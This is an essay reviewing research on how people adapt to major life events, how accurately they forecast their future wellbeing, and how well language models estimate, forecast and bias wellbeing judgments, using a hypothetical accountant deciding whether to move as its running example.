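Married Germans who separated were already an average of 0.49 points below their earlier satisfaction in the year before they parted. The gap was 0.60 points in the first year apart, 0.41 in the second, and about 0.2 in the third and fourth. It disappeared only after five years. An adviser would have been roughly right to say that the worst would be over after two years, but wrong to promise full recovery by then.

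Some of these people had found a new partner. Clark and colleagues left out anyone who remarried, and still could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt completely to divorce. That doesn't confirm the hypothesis, since a small lasting loss can be hard to detect in a few hundred people. Even in Odermatt and Stutzer's data, the statistical uncertainty after five years allows for an average gain or loss of about 0.2 points. Other analyses of panel surveys have linked divorce to a lasting fall in satisfaction, so the question isn't settled.

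These averages have two other limits for someone thinking of leaving. They combine people who ended a marriage with people whose spouse ended it, though Eastwick's small study of students suggests the two groups expect and feel different things. They also leave out unmarried couples, because the researchers counted people as separated only if they were married and lived apart from their spouse.

A second divorce seems to be easier than the first. Luhmann and Eid found that life satisfaction was higher at the second divorce than at the first, the opposite of what they found for unemployment. People may learn to cope with divorce, or they may leave a second marriage before it makes them as unhappy as the first did.

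### What people expected, and what happened five years later

Between 1991 and 2004, the German interviewers followed the life satisfaction question by asking people how they thought they would feel in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer compared the predictions people made in their first interview after a major event with the satisfaction the same group reported five years later. Neither question mentioned the event, which avoids the mismatch Levine and her colleagues had found in earlier research.

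All figures in the table are differences from the person's own satisfaction at least three years before the event, or at least four for divorce. The last column is the predicted figure minus the reported one, so a negative number means people were too pessimistic. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| Event | First year after | Predicted for five years ahead | Reported five years later | Forecast error |
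|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 (no reliable error) |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 (no reliable error) |

People expected some recovery after every bad event, but not always enough. To measure how much they missed, Odermatt and Stutzer adapted the projection-bias formula from the previous section:

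unforeseen share = (predicted − later satisfaction) ÷ (satisfaction just after the event − later satisfaction)

For widows and widowers, the ratio is (−0.62 − 0.02) ÷ (−1.24 − 0.02), or about 0.5, so they foresaw about half of their recovery. The unforeseen share was about a third for unemployment, 56% for disability and 48% for the fading of happiness after a wedding. The evidence for marriage is the weakest of the four, because the error shrank to about a third of its original size when the researchers kept only people who had given both a prediction and a later report.

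Widowed people might be too pessimistic because they underestimate how well they will cope, or because they don't expect to meet anyone new. Odermatt and Stutzer looked at people who were still widowed five years later. These people hadn't found a new partner, so they can't have been too pessimistic about finding one, but their error was almost exactly as large as that of widowed people overall. Most of the error must therefore come from underestimating how far they would adapt. People who stayed unemployed tended instead to be too optimistic about how satisfied they would be, though the group was too small to be sure.

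The result for separation is the most relevant to relationship advice. People whose marriage had just ended expected to be back to normal in five years, and on average they were. Given the impact bias, one would expect their forecasts to be too pessimistic, as with widowhood. Perhaps people who separate have had longer to imagine life afterwards, and some of them wanted to separate.

However, people made these forecasts after the event, when they already knew how bad it felt. Someone who is still deciding whether to leave has to predict the first year as well as the recovery. Odermatt and Stutzer acknowledge that their results may not carry over to forecasts made before a choice. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because people who have just rated their present life as a 5 may pick a number close to 5 for the future. But that alone should have made the newly separated too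 pessimistic as well, and they weren't.

Other researchers using the German panel found that young people generally overestimate how satisfied they will be in five years, while older people underestimate it. Odermatt and Stutzer adjusted for this, but when an adviser hears a pessimistic forecast from a 70-year-old or an optimistic one from a 25-year-old, the forecast partly reflects the person's age.

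There is some evidence that people learn from experience. In an exploratory analysis, people marrying or losing a job for the second time tended to make smaller errors in predicting their wellbeing than first-timers. But most people don't go through divorce or widowhood often enough to become good at predicting how these events will affect them.

### Deciding by coin toss

In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Levitt (2020) used coin tosses to randomise decisions such as quitting a job or ending a relationship. In January 2013 he opened a website for people struggling to decide. He recruited them mainly through the podcast and blog of *Freakonomics*, the popular economics series he co-writes, but also through Reddit and newspaper articles. Visitors chose a question such as "Should I quit my job?", rated their current happiness, estimated how likely they were to make the change and tossed a virtual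 coin. Depending on the result, the website encouraged them either to make the change within two months or to leave things as they were for at least that long.

In about a year, visitors made 22,511 usable coin tosses. Of these, 2,186 were about quitting a job, 1,686 about breaking up and 762 about moving. Levitt sent each person a survey after two months and another after six. About 30% had also named a friend or relative, whom he surveyed separately.

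After two months, people whose coin toss favoured a change were 25 percentage points more likely to have made it than those whose toss favoured the status quo. The difference was 11 points for decisions that independent raters had judged important. It was 17 points for breaking up, 6 for quitting a job and close to zero for moving.

Among people facing important decisions, those who had made a change were about 1 point happier after six months than those who hadn't. This is the kind of comparison that selection can distort. The people who made changes were younger, less educated, less likely to be married and on lower incomes, and they probably differed in ways that Levitt couldn't measure. He therefore compared people by how their coin had landed, which was pure chance:

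effect of changing = difference in happiness between the two coin groups ÷ difference in the share who changed

For important decisions, his estimates imply that after six months the group whose coin favoured change was about 0.24 points happier than the other group. The share of people who had made a change was also 11.2 percentage points higher in that group. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives an effect of about 2.2 points for each person the coin persuaded to change. The same calculation at two months gave 0.6 points, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

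| Decision | Estimated effect on happiness after six months | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | +2.2 | 0.7 |
| Quitting a job | +5.2 | 2.3 |
| Breaking up | +2.7 | 1.3 |
| Moving | +3.2 | 2.8 |
| Going back to school | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Having a child | −0.5 | 1.3 |

Levitt calls the happiness scale seven-point in some places and ten-point in another, but the average answers were close to 7, which makes sense only on a ten-point scale. Even on that scale, a gain of 5.2 points from quitting a job is hard to believe, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to nearly 10 points. For quitting and breaking up, the data support the direction of the effect much better than its size. For moving, going back to school and having a child, the effect could be positive or negative.

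Levitt's calculation assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. Suppose a woman's coin favours staying with her partner, but she leaves anyway and feels guilty about ignoring the result. Her guilt lowers the average happiness of people whose coin favoured staying, which makes leaving look better than it is.

Many people also didn't answer the surveys, and 3,655 never received the second one because the experiment had ended. According to reports from friends and relatives, people who followed the coin were more likely to reply than people who ignored it. Levitt estimates that this accounts for 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions after six months. It would be a bigger problem for the happiness estimates if contented people replied more often when their coin had favoured change, and discontented people replied more often when it had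 favoured staying. Levitt found no sign of this, but his six-month check covered only 478 people and could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

People who have just left a job or a partner have a reason to say that they are happier. But their friends also rated people who had made a change as happier than those who had not, by about the same margin as in the self-ratings. There were too few ratings from friends to repeat the coin-based calculation with them.

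The participants were also unusual, in that they tended to be young, male, highly educated and fond of *Freakonomics*, and all were willing to toss a coin over a life decision. More importantly, they were undecided. If someone seemed to have already decided, the website told them so but still let them toss. The results don't apply to someone who is fairly sure she wants to stay.

In the paper, Levitt calls his results "merely suggestive", but in the publisher's press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he recommends that anyone who can't decide should choose the change. The experiment gives some support to that rule for people torn about quitting or breaking up, but much less for people torn about having a child. If the lift from a new job fades within a year or so, a survey after six months may have measured it near its peak.

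Levitt didn't ask people to predict their happiness, so he can't show that bad forecasts held them back. People who are torn presumably expect the two options to be about equally good, and if they were right, the two coin groups would have ended up equally happy. They may have overestimated how much a change would hurt, which would be consistent with immune neglect, or they may have known they would be happier but lacked the nerve to act.

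### When "you will get used to it" is true

The largest summary of this research is *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis that combined results from 188 publications covering 65,911 people, all followed over time. It examined eight events, including divorce, unemployment and relocation, and found that the effects differed from event to event and did not depend on how desirable the event is supposed to be. An adviser therefore can't use whether an event seems good or bad to predict how someone will adapt to it.

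They also found that most events had stronger and more consistent effects on how people judge their lives than on their everyday feelings. Someone who is told "You will get used to it" may therefore find that their mood recovers sooner than their life satisfaction.

On average, wellbeing returns to its earlier level about three years after people are widowed, and it probably also recovers after separation, in about five years. The psychologist Richard Lucas found that the peak in wellbeing around a marriage passes within a couple of years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*. Wellbeing recovers only partly after people become disabled, and those in the German panel were still about 0.4 points below their earlier satisfaction after six years or more. It mostly does not recover in people who stay unemployed.

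Even where people return to their earlier level of wellbeing on average, a particular person may not. *Predicting wellbeing over one year* (2023) notes that earlier research found large differences between people who had been through the same event, with some adapting and others not. An average change of zero five years after a separation could mean that everyone recovered, or that half of the people were a point happier than before and the other half a point less happy.

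An earlier example assumed that the accountant would get used to her raise but go on missing her friends. A University of Basel press release about Odermatt and Stutzer's work, published by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, gives this some support, stating that people tend to adapt easily to material goods but less easily to social circumstances. However, the study didn't measure pay rises or friendships, and the bereaved, who had suffered the greatest social loss in it, recovered fully on average.

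## How well can AI models estimate a person's wellbeing?

Averages from panel surveys describe thousands of people, but the accountant wants to know about her own life. An assistant might try to estimate how satisfied she is now, how satisfied she will be in five years, or how much moving would change her satisfaction. Researchers have tested language models most thoroughly on present satisfaction, because they can check the answer by asking the person. Her decision depends on the effect of moving, and a model that estimates present satisfaction well may still estimate that effect poorly.

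### Estimating how satisfied someone is now

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested how closely four language models could estimate people's own ratings of their life satisfaction. They took 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, which asks people about their lives and attitudes, and turned each person's answers into a short profile. The profile included facts such as age, job and income, and attitudes such as how free the person felt. The models predicted each person's life satisfaction from the profile, without seeing anyone's actual rating.

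For comparison, the researchers also predicted the ratings with ordinary regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each answer. They fitted the weights to the ratings of 80% of respondents and tested the predictions on the other 20%. The regression was off by 1.37 points on average. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B were off by 1.57, Gemma 3 27B was off by 1.80, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell in between.

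This comparison favours the regression, which learned from about 51,000 ratings in the same survey. A simpler standard is to guess the average for everybody. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), reports that the actual ratings averaged 7.0 with a standard deviation of 2.28. If the ratings followed a bell curve, guessing 7.0 would miss by about 1.8 points on average. By this rough calculation, the best language models reduced the error by about 14% and the regression by about 25%. Gemma did no better than the constant guess, partly because its predictions averaged a full point too low.

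All the methods made their largest errors for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and the language models did worse there than the regression. Some of this error is unavoidable because cautious predictions stay near the middle of the scale. It still matters for advice, because someone who asks whether to leave a partner may be much unhappier than you would expect from their job, health and income.

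### Which factors the models misjudged

Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by running one regression on people's actual ratings and another on each model's predictions, then comparing the weights. The models exaggerated how much lower satisfaction is among people who are unemployed or in poor health. They also gave too much weight to education, which has little connection with satisfaction after accounting for income, health and marriage. Claude was the exception on education, according to the earlier version. All four models gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt.

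Uneven errors like these can change how a model ranks a person's options. Suppose someone is choosing between a demanding degree and a job that leaves them in control of their time. If the model overestimates how much education contributes to wellbeing and underestimates how much freedom does, both errors will favour the degree.

The models also understated the differences between countries. After the researchers adjusted for people's circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the US level. They missed the high satisfaction that people report in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and placed Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only slightly below average. The Iraqi figures may be unreliable, however. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*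 (Powdthavee, 2026), a later paper by one of the same researchers, reports that many Iraqi respondents' recorded satisfaction is almost identical to their recorded income position.

The error on income also depended on the country. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same slope in less and more developed countries. They therefore underestimated the importance of income in less developed countries and overestimated it in more developed ones. If the accountant lives in Germany, adjusting her assistant to give income more weight could make its advice worse.

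### Do the models go by similar wording?

Pataranutaporn and colleagues propose two explanations for these errors. One is that the models learned mostly from text written in rich countries with widespread internet access. The errors were larger in countries with lower incomes and fewer internet users, but those countries also differ from richer, more connected ones in many other ways.

The other explanation is that the models rely on word associations. People often write about education as a route to success, so a model may link it to satisfaction more strongly than survey data supports. To test this, the researchers invented pairs of habits with no real connection to wellbeing, such as listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion. They gave the models fake research papers in which one habit raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. Then they added a habit to a real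 respondent's profile and asked the models to predict the respondent's life satisfaction.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues placed five habits that the papers hadn't mentioned between the two in each pair, ordered by similarity of meaning. In the list published with the earlier version, "hear messages from mythical beings" comes next to the unicorn voices, and keeping a dragon as a pet comes next to the dinosaur.

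The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually along the whole series, not just for the two habits in the fake papers, so the models had learned more than what the papers said. The pattern reversed when the researchers swapped which habit was supposed to be good, and fake papers about unrelated habits didn't produce the pattern. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too little to distinguish from those it made without the papers. The study reports 2,800 prompts per model in one place and 8,400 in another, so the exact size of the experiment is unclear.

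The experiment shows that some models extend a finding to things that sound similar. This may not always be a mistake, since a person who believed the papers might also guess that a dragon is like a dinosaur. The experiment also didn't test whether this generalising caused the error on education. The risk for advice is that a model which has learned from many stories about emigrating could apply them to the accountant's move, even though she would be four hours away by train and could still visit her friends at weekends.

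The researchers also tried to correct Claude's prediction that people in four sub-Saharan countries were about as satisfied as Americans, or more so. They added a research finding to the prompt, saying that sub-Saharan countries tend to report lower satisfaction than many other regions. Claude's predictions for those countries fell and became more accurate, but some error remained. Its predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, although the added sentence gave no information about any particular country there. Developers who give an assistant a finding about one subject, such as that people get used to higher pay, should therefore check whether its predictions about other subjects, such as friendships, change too.

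### How much of a person's wellbeing is predictable?

An average error of 1.57 points is easier to judge when compared with the best accuracy anyone could achieve. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the US. It measured accuracy using *R*², the share of the variation in people's wellbeing ratings that a method can predict. A score of 0 means the method does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it predicts every rating exactly.

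The researchers' best machine-learning method reached an *R*² of 0.13 to 0.14 using standard facts such as age, health, income, work and marital status. They then added all the other survey variables except mental health and other direct questions about wellbeing. With this wider set, which covered personality, relationships and neighbourhoods and had about 450 variables in Germany and the UK, the method reached 0.32 in Germany, 0.28 in the US and 0.24 in the UK.

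Smaller studies have found results in a similar range:

- *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures using machine learning* reports that 37 predictors explained 33.6% of the variation in students' life satisfaction, and the best five alone explained 31.2%.
- *Understanding Key Predictors of Life Satisfaction in a Nationally Representative Sample*, a study of 6,784 Koreans, reports about 31%. Its strongest predictor was satisfaction with living standards, which is close to asking about life satisfaction itself.
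- *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity as predictors* reports only about 13% among Arabic-speaking adults, using a few measures of distress, exercise, and internet and phone habits.

The result for students suggests that an assistant could ask a few good questions and learn most of what it would from a long questionnaire.

Even an *R*² of 0.30 leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person:

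spread of errors = spread of ratings × √(1 − *R*²)

Scores in the World Values Survey have a standard deviation of 2.28 points. A model that explained 30% of the variation in those scores would make errors with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, only about 16% smaller than if it predicted the average score for everyone.

No method could reach an *R*² of 1, because people's ratings also depend on passing moods and other chance influences. Oparina and colleagues cite earlier research that asked people the same question twice and found a correlation of 0.59 between their answers. They treat this as the upper limit on *R*². If the same limit applied to the World Values Survey, even the best possible method would miss by about 1.2 points on average. By that standard, the language models' errors of 1.57 to 1.80 are not as bad as they first appear, but could still be reduced.

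Some studies report much higher figures on an easier task, sorting people into categories. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (Khan, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) used a Danish survey of 19,000 people and reports an accuracy of 93.8%, which is the share of people placed in the right category. If 90 out of 100 people are satisfied, a method that calls everyone satisfied is 90% accurate but identifies none of the dissatisfied people. The Danish method scored 73% on a measure that gives each category equal weight.

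### Have newer models improved?

The four models in the 64-country study were small or are now out of date. In September 2026, Powdthavee ran a similar test on six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. He reports how widely the predictions varied rather than how far off each one was, so it's unclear from his study whether the newer models improve on the earlier error of 1.57.

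The predictions still varied much less than people's real ratings. Among people with similar incomes, the spread of Gemini's predictions was 24% narrower than the spread of survey ratings, and the other five models' spreads were 53–60% narrower. As in the survey, however, predicted life satisfaction varied more among poorer people than among richer people.

A narrow spread isn't necessarily a fault. A method that can predict only part of the variation should keep its predictions closer to the average:

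ideal spread of predictions = spread of ratings × √*R*²

With an *R*² of 0.30, the ideal spread of predictions would be about 45% narrower than the spread of actual wellbeing scores. Gemini's wider spread would be justified only if its *R*² were about 0.57, close to the limit Oparina and colleagues describe. Otherwise, its predictions varied too much. Powdthavee also found that ordinary regression produced too narrow a spread, so overly narrow predictions aren't unique to language models.

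The newer models all predicted that satisfaction rises slightly more steeply with income than the survey showed, whereas the older ones predicted too small a rise. This doesn't show that the newer models overcorrected, because the 2025 study compared people who were alike in other respects, while Powdthavee's comparison includes everything that tends to go with a higher income, such as education and secure work. A model could underrate the effect of income itself and still predict too steep a rise by overrating education. Powdthavee also switched off step-by-step reasoning for three of the six models, which might do better with it on.

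### Predicting satisfaction years ahead

A forecast of someone's wellbeing five years from now has to allow for events that haven't happened yet, such as illness or redundancy. But it can be easier in one way than estimating their present satisfaction from a profile, because the forecaster may already know how they rate their life now. Most people's wellbeing is fairly stable, so predicting no change will often be about right.

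Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 35 language models on a survey that had followed Americans since 1986. The models used a person's earlier answers to predict that person's answer to a question in 2019. The best model was right 65% of the time. The researchers estimated that raising this by 5 percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power in the first stage of training, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%. This estimate is a reason not to expect larger models alone to solve the problem. However, the survey covered many subjects besides wellbeing, and the models hadn't gone through post-training, so the estimate is weak evidence of what today's assistants can do.

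Training a model on life histories can improve its predictions. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on records of about 52,000 people from the German panel and tested it on about 13,000 others. Given the first part of someone's life, the model correctly predicted the type of the next major event 61.6% of the time, slightly better than a standard machine-learning method, at 58.2%. It did much better on timing, getting both the event and the person's age right 35% of the time, compared with 15% for the standard method.

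The model could also reconstruct people's life satisfaction from the events in their lives, including the fall after a medical diagnosis, but the diagnosis was already in the record. Someone asking about the next five years can't supply the events, so the model would have to predict those too. Its list of events also left out moving house, which makes the model a poor guide for the accountant. It produces one future at a time without a reliable measure of uncertainty, so a prediction of 7 might mean "almost certainly 7" or "anywhere from 4 to 9".

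### Estimating what a choice would change

The accountant needs to know the difference between two futures:

effect of moving = satisfaction if she moves − satisfaction if she stays

The error in this estimate is the error for moving minus the error for staying. If an assistant overestimates or underestimates both by the same amount, the errors cancel. Suppose her satisfaction in two years would really be 7.0 if she stayed and 6.7 if she moved.

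| | If she stays | If she moves | Estimated effect | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would really happen | 7.0 | 6.7 | −0.3 | – |
| Assistant A | 6.8 | 6.9 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| Assistant B | 5.5 | 5.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |

Suppose two AI assistants predict how satisfied a woman would be if she moved to another city and if she stayed. Assistant A's predictions are far more accurate for both cities, but it wrongly favours the move. Assistant B correctly favours staying, although its predictions of her satisfaction are badly wrong. Since she can live through only one of the two futures, a test could compare the predictions only with her later rating of the city she chose, and A would score better whichever city that was.

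Much of the information that helps a model estimate present satisfaction is also of little use for comparing options. In the German and British surveys, Oparina and colleagues found that being prone to worry was among the strongest predictors of satisfaction. If the accountant worries a lot, she will probably still do so in the new city. Knowing this makes the model's predictions of her satisfaction in either city more accurate, but barely changes the difference between them.

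Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this problem arises in practice. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either did exercises meant to change their views or behaviour on climate change or were in a comparison group. Three language models predicted each person's answers on a scale of 0 to 100. Their predictions were off by 24 to 26 points, almost as close as those of statistical methods trained on real answers, which were off by 23 to 24. But when Li and Ji used the predictions to estimate how much the exercises had changed people's answers, the language models' estimates were off by about 9 points and the statistical methods' estimates by about 4.

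Adding answers from similar people to the prompt made the models' predictions of individual answers more accurate overall, but it made their estimates of the effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. Telling the models to reason from a psychological theory about values and behaviour improved the effect estimates in eight of nine comparisons without consistently improving the predictions of individual answers. A developer who chose the prompt that best predicted people's answers would therefore have chosen the wrong one for estimating effects.

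Li and Ji studied small, older models and climate attitudes, so the size of these errors may not carry over to life decisions. Predicted effects still need to be tested separately, because even a newer model that estimated everyone's present satisfaction perfectly would have learned only how people with different lives compare. People who move, for example, differ from those who stay in other ways that affect their happiness, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of moving.

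Powdthavee's study comes closest to testing a choice. He took the profiles of 2,000 people and changed only their income, giving each person all ten positions on the survey's income scale. For each step up, Claude Sonnet 5 predicted 0.154 points more life satisfaction. If the accountant's new salary moved her up two steps, Claude would add about 0.3 points to her predicted life satisfaction. But none of the 2,000 people actually had their income changed, so nobody knows whether 0.154 is right. The calculation also holds her friendships, home and working hours constant, though the new job would change all three.

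Powdthavee cites research by Ashokkumar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, in which language models could put the effects of experimental treatments in roughly the right order but misjudged their size. That is encouraging for advice, which mainly depends on getting the order right. But those experiments measured average effects across groups, and a move that makes most people happier could still be wrong for someone who lives ten minutes from her closest friends.

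## Do AI models inherit or correct impact bias and focalism?

If the accountant asks an assistant how she will feel after moving away from her friends, it may predict months of loneliness. That prediction could be exaggerated for the same reasons as her own. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. But the same text includes decades of research on that mistake, so a model might correct for it. Post-training could also introduce errors that people don't make.

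If models repeat the beliefs in human text, their forecasts should be wrong in the same direction as people's and by a similar amount. A *base model* (a model before post-training) should already make this error. Its forecasts should also become milder when the prompt describes the rest of a person's week, as the football fans' predictions did after they thought about their other activities.

If models correct people's errors, their forecasts should match what people later report more closely than people's own forecasts do, and giving the model a description of an ordinary week should change its forecasts little. Models do seem able to use knowledge about human behaviour to make predictions. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, GPT-4 predicted the results of a behavioural experiment about as accurately as researchers in the field.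 But a model that can explain the impact bias could still exaggerate how much a breakup will affect the person asking about it.

Post-training might add errors, for example if the people or models that rate answers prefer cheerful or cautious ones. If it does, a base model and the assistant built from it should give different forecasts. The same model could inherit impact bias and focalism on some questions, correct them on others, and make errors added by post-training on others.

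### How ten models rated wins and losses

Marks and Vollberg asked ten models how they would feel about winning or losing money. They told each model that it was taking part in a study and would pick one of two shapes, with a 50% chance of winning (or losing) a stated sum and otherwise getting nothing. The model then rated how it would feel about the win or loss, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The sums ranged from 20p to £12. Nine of the models were post-trained, and the tenth, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was a base model.

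In *single evaluation*, each prompt contained one outcome. In *joint evaluation*, one prompt listed all 40 wins and losses, and the model rated them together. In an intermediate version, the model rated one outcome at a time with access to its earlier answers. Only OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 did all three versions.

The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings:

size of rating = β × (amount in pounds)^ρ

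Here β is the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ describes how quickly ratings grow with the amount. If ρ is 1, twice the money gets twice the rating. If ρ is close to 0, the amount hardly matters. For GPT-5 nano's ratings of wins, ρ was 0.16 in single evaluation and 0.98 in joint evaluation. The fitted curves give these ratings:

| Win | Rated alone | Rated with the other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
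| 20p | 21 | 0.3 |
| £1 | 27 | 1.6 |
| £12 | 40 | 18 |

When each win is rated alone, a 20p win gets 21 points out of a possible 50, and a £12 win gets less than 42. Across the nine post-trained models, the exponents relating these standalone ratings to win size ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The standard estimate for people is about 0.88, but it comes from choices between bets rather than ratings of feelings.

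Taken literally, the single ratings greatly exaggerate people's happiness, since hardly anyone is that happy about 20p. But the ratings may reflect how models use an unfamiliar scale rather than how strongly they predict people will feel, because a model given only one outcome has no information about whether the top of the scale stands for winning £12 or for the birth of a child.

In single evaluation, most models also rated wins more intensely than losses of the same size. On average, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of up to £2 at 76% of the maximum and losses of up to £2 at 19%. Eight of the nine post-trained models showed this pattern at all amounts, while Llama 3.1 70B showed it only above about £2.

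The base model also favoured wins, so post-training probably isn't the whole explanation. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may have picked up the pattern from language itself, because people use positive emotion words more often than negative ones. In that case, the models would have inherited an error from human text that isn't a human forecasting error. The evidence is thin because it comes from one base model, which the researchers tested earlier with slightly different prompts, and only 62% of its runs favoured wins.

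People who did the same task rated wins and losses about equally. They rated one outcome after another and could remember their earlier answers, so the intermediate version is the fairest comparison. In that version, Kimi showed no reliable difference between wins and losses. GPT-5 nano rated small wins more intensely than small losses, but above about £10 it rated losses more intensely. The models therefore differ from people less clearly than they do in the single ratings.

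The models also chose between gambles and sure sums. Most usually took the option with the higher average payout, and their own ratings of how the outcomes would feel didn't reliably explain their choices better than the money did. If life advice works the same way, a developer could correct an assistant's happiness forecasts without changing what it recommends.

### One future at a time, or side by side?

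Psychologists have found a similar difference between single and joint evaluation in people, who find some things hard to judge alone but easy to compare. For example, someone who has never measured a flat has little sense of how big 58 square metres is, but can tell that a flat of that size is smaller than one of 70.

People who compare options side by side also tend to overestimate how differently those options will make them feel. The psychologists Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang named this *distinction bias*. The accountant sees both salaries when she decides, but afterwards she will live on only one and may seldom think about the other.

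So the nearly straight line in joint evaluation isn't necessarily a better forecast. Suppose one job would raise her salary by £5,000 and another by £10,000. A model would rate the larger raise only 12% higher with an exponent of 0.16, but 97% higher with an exponent of 0.98. If each additional pound really does add less happiness than the last, rating the raises separately could understate the difference in happiness, and rating them together could overstate it.

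An assistant's answer may therefore depend on whether she asks about the two jobs in separate conversations or in one. Marks and Vollberg found the same change in a second task about share prices, so it isn't limited to gambling. The intermediate version also moved ratings towards a straight line without changing the answer format, which suggests that comparison itself has an effect.

The largest sum in the gambling task was £12, so nobody knows whether the exponents hold for salaries, let alone friendships. The models also rated outcomes as if they had won or lost the money themselves, and they might answer differently when forecasting for a user. Nobody won or lost any money, so there were no later feelings to compare with the ratings.

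The experiment doesn't test focalism either, because it asked about feelings towards the win itself rather than general mood.

### Do models expect things to go well?

The accountant's happiness in the new city will depend partly on whether the job lasts and whether she makes friends. An assistant that overestimated her chances would make the move look too attractive, even if it predicted exactly how each outcome would feel to her.

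Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about 60 situations, such as someone taking an exam. One prompt asked for the probability of success and another for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, so the researchers scored the difference:

skew = probability of success + probability of failure − 100

A positive score counts as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7.

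The formula doesn't justify those labels. A model that puts success at 70% and failure at 45% scores +15, but so does a much more pessimistic model that puts success at 45% and failure at 70%. A positive score shows that a model tends to overrate whichever outcome it is asked about. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, scored +13.1 because its estimates averaged about 57% for success and about 56% for failure.

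This resembles focalism more than optimism, because the outcome named in the question gets too much weight and the alternative too little. If the accountant asks "Will I make friends there?", she may get a more hopeful answer than if she asks "Will I fail to make friends there?" An assistant with this tendency could exaggerate her fears as easily as her hopes.

The study gives better evidence about post-training. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered the score in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family, by 15 to 41 points. Two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Post-training can change how a model judges probabilities, and the direction of the change seems to depend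 on the developer's method.

In a smaller trial, seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative. For six of them, the two ratings added up to much less than 100. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as caution, but it shows only that the models were reluctant to endorse either option, not that they preferred staying put.

Optimism can also come from the user. *Large Language Models Reinforce Positivity Bias Toward Personal Future in Humans*, a conference poster by Tai, Chen and colleagues (2025), reports that people were positive about their own futures and that models matched the emotional tone of the prompts.

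### How long do models expect a change to last?

The impact bias applies to how long a feeling lasts as well as how intense it is, and a small error about how quickly a feeling fades can lead to a large error over time. Suppose the accountant's mood falls by 20 points when she moves, and half of the remaining drop disappears each month. After five months, her mood will be less than 1 point below normal. A forecaster who thinks that only a fifth disappears each month will predict that it is still almost 7 points below.

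*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested how well AI models judge how long changes in a series of numbers will last. The models predicted later values from past ones, in a task that economists had already given to people. People in such experiments tend to expect recent changes to last longer than they do. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged persistence almost correctly when predicting the next value, but showed human-like biases when predicting further ahead. Smaller models showed those biases even for the next value.

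If the same happened with feelings, a model could predict next week's feelings accurately but be too pessimistic about next year's. However, these models are old, and a series of numbers doesn't include the ways people come to terms with a loss.

### Can a better prompt correct the forecast?

When the prompt stated the probability of an outcome, the models in Cho and Koshiyama's study repeated it, and the skew disappeared. This is encouraging for assistants that can look up how people usually do after a separation, though deciding whether the figure applies to the user is harder.

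Warning a model about its bias had less effect. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, compared with a skew of 10. Since the skew doesn't measure optimism, they may also have warned the model about the wrong problem.

People can sometimes improve a guess by averaging several guesses. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested a version of this on newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model gave five estimates in a single response, with a weight for each, instead of one answer. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked directly, and the weighted average of its five estimates was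 1.925%.

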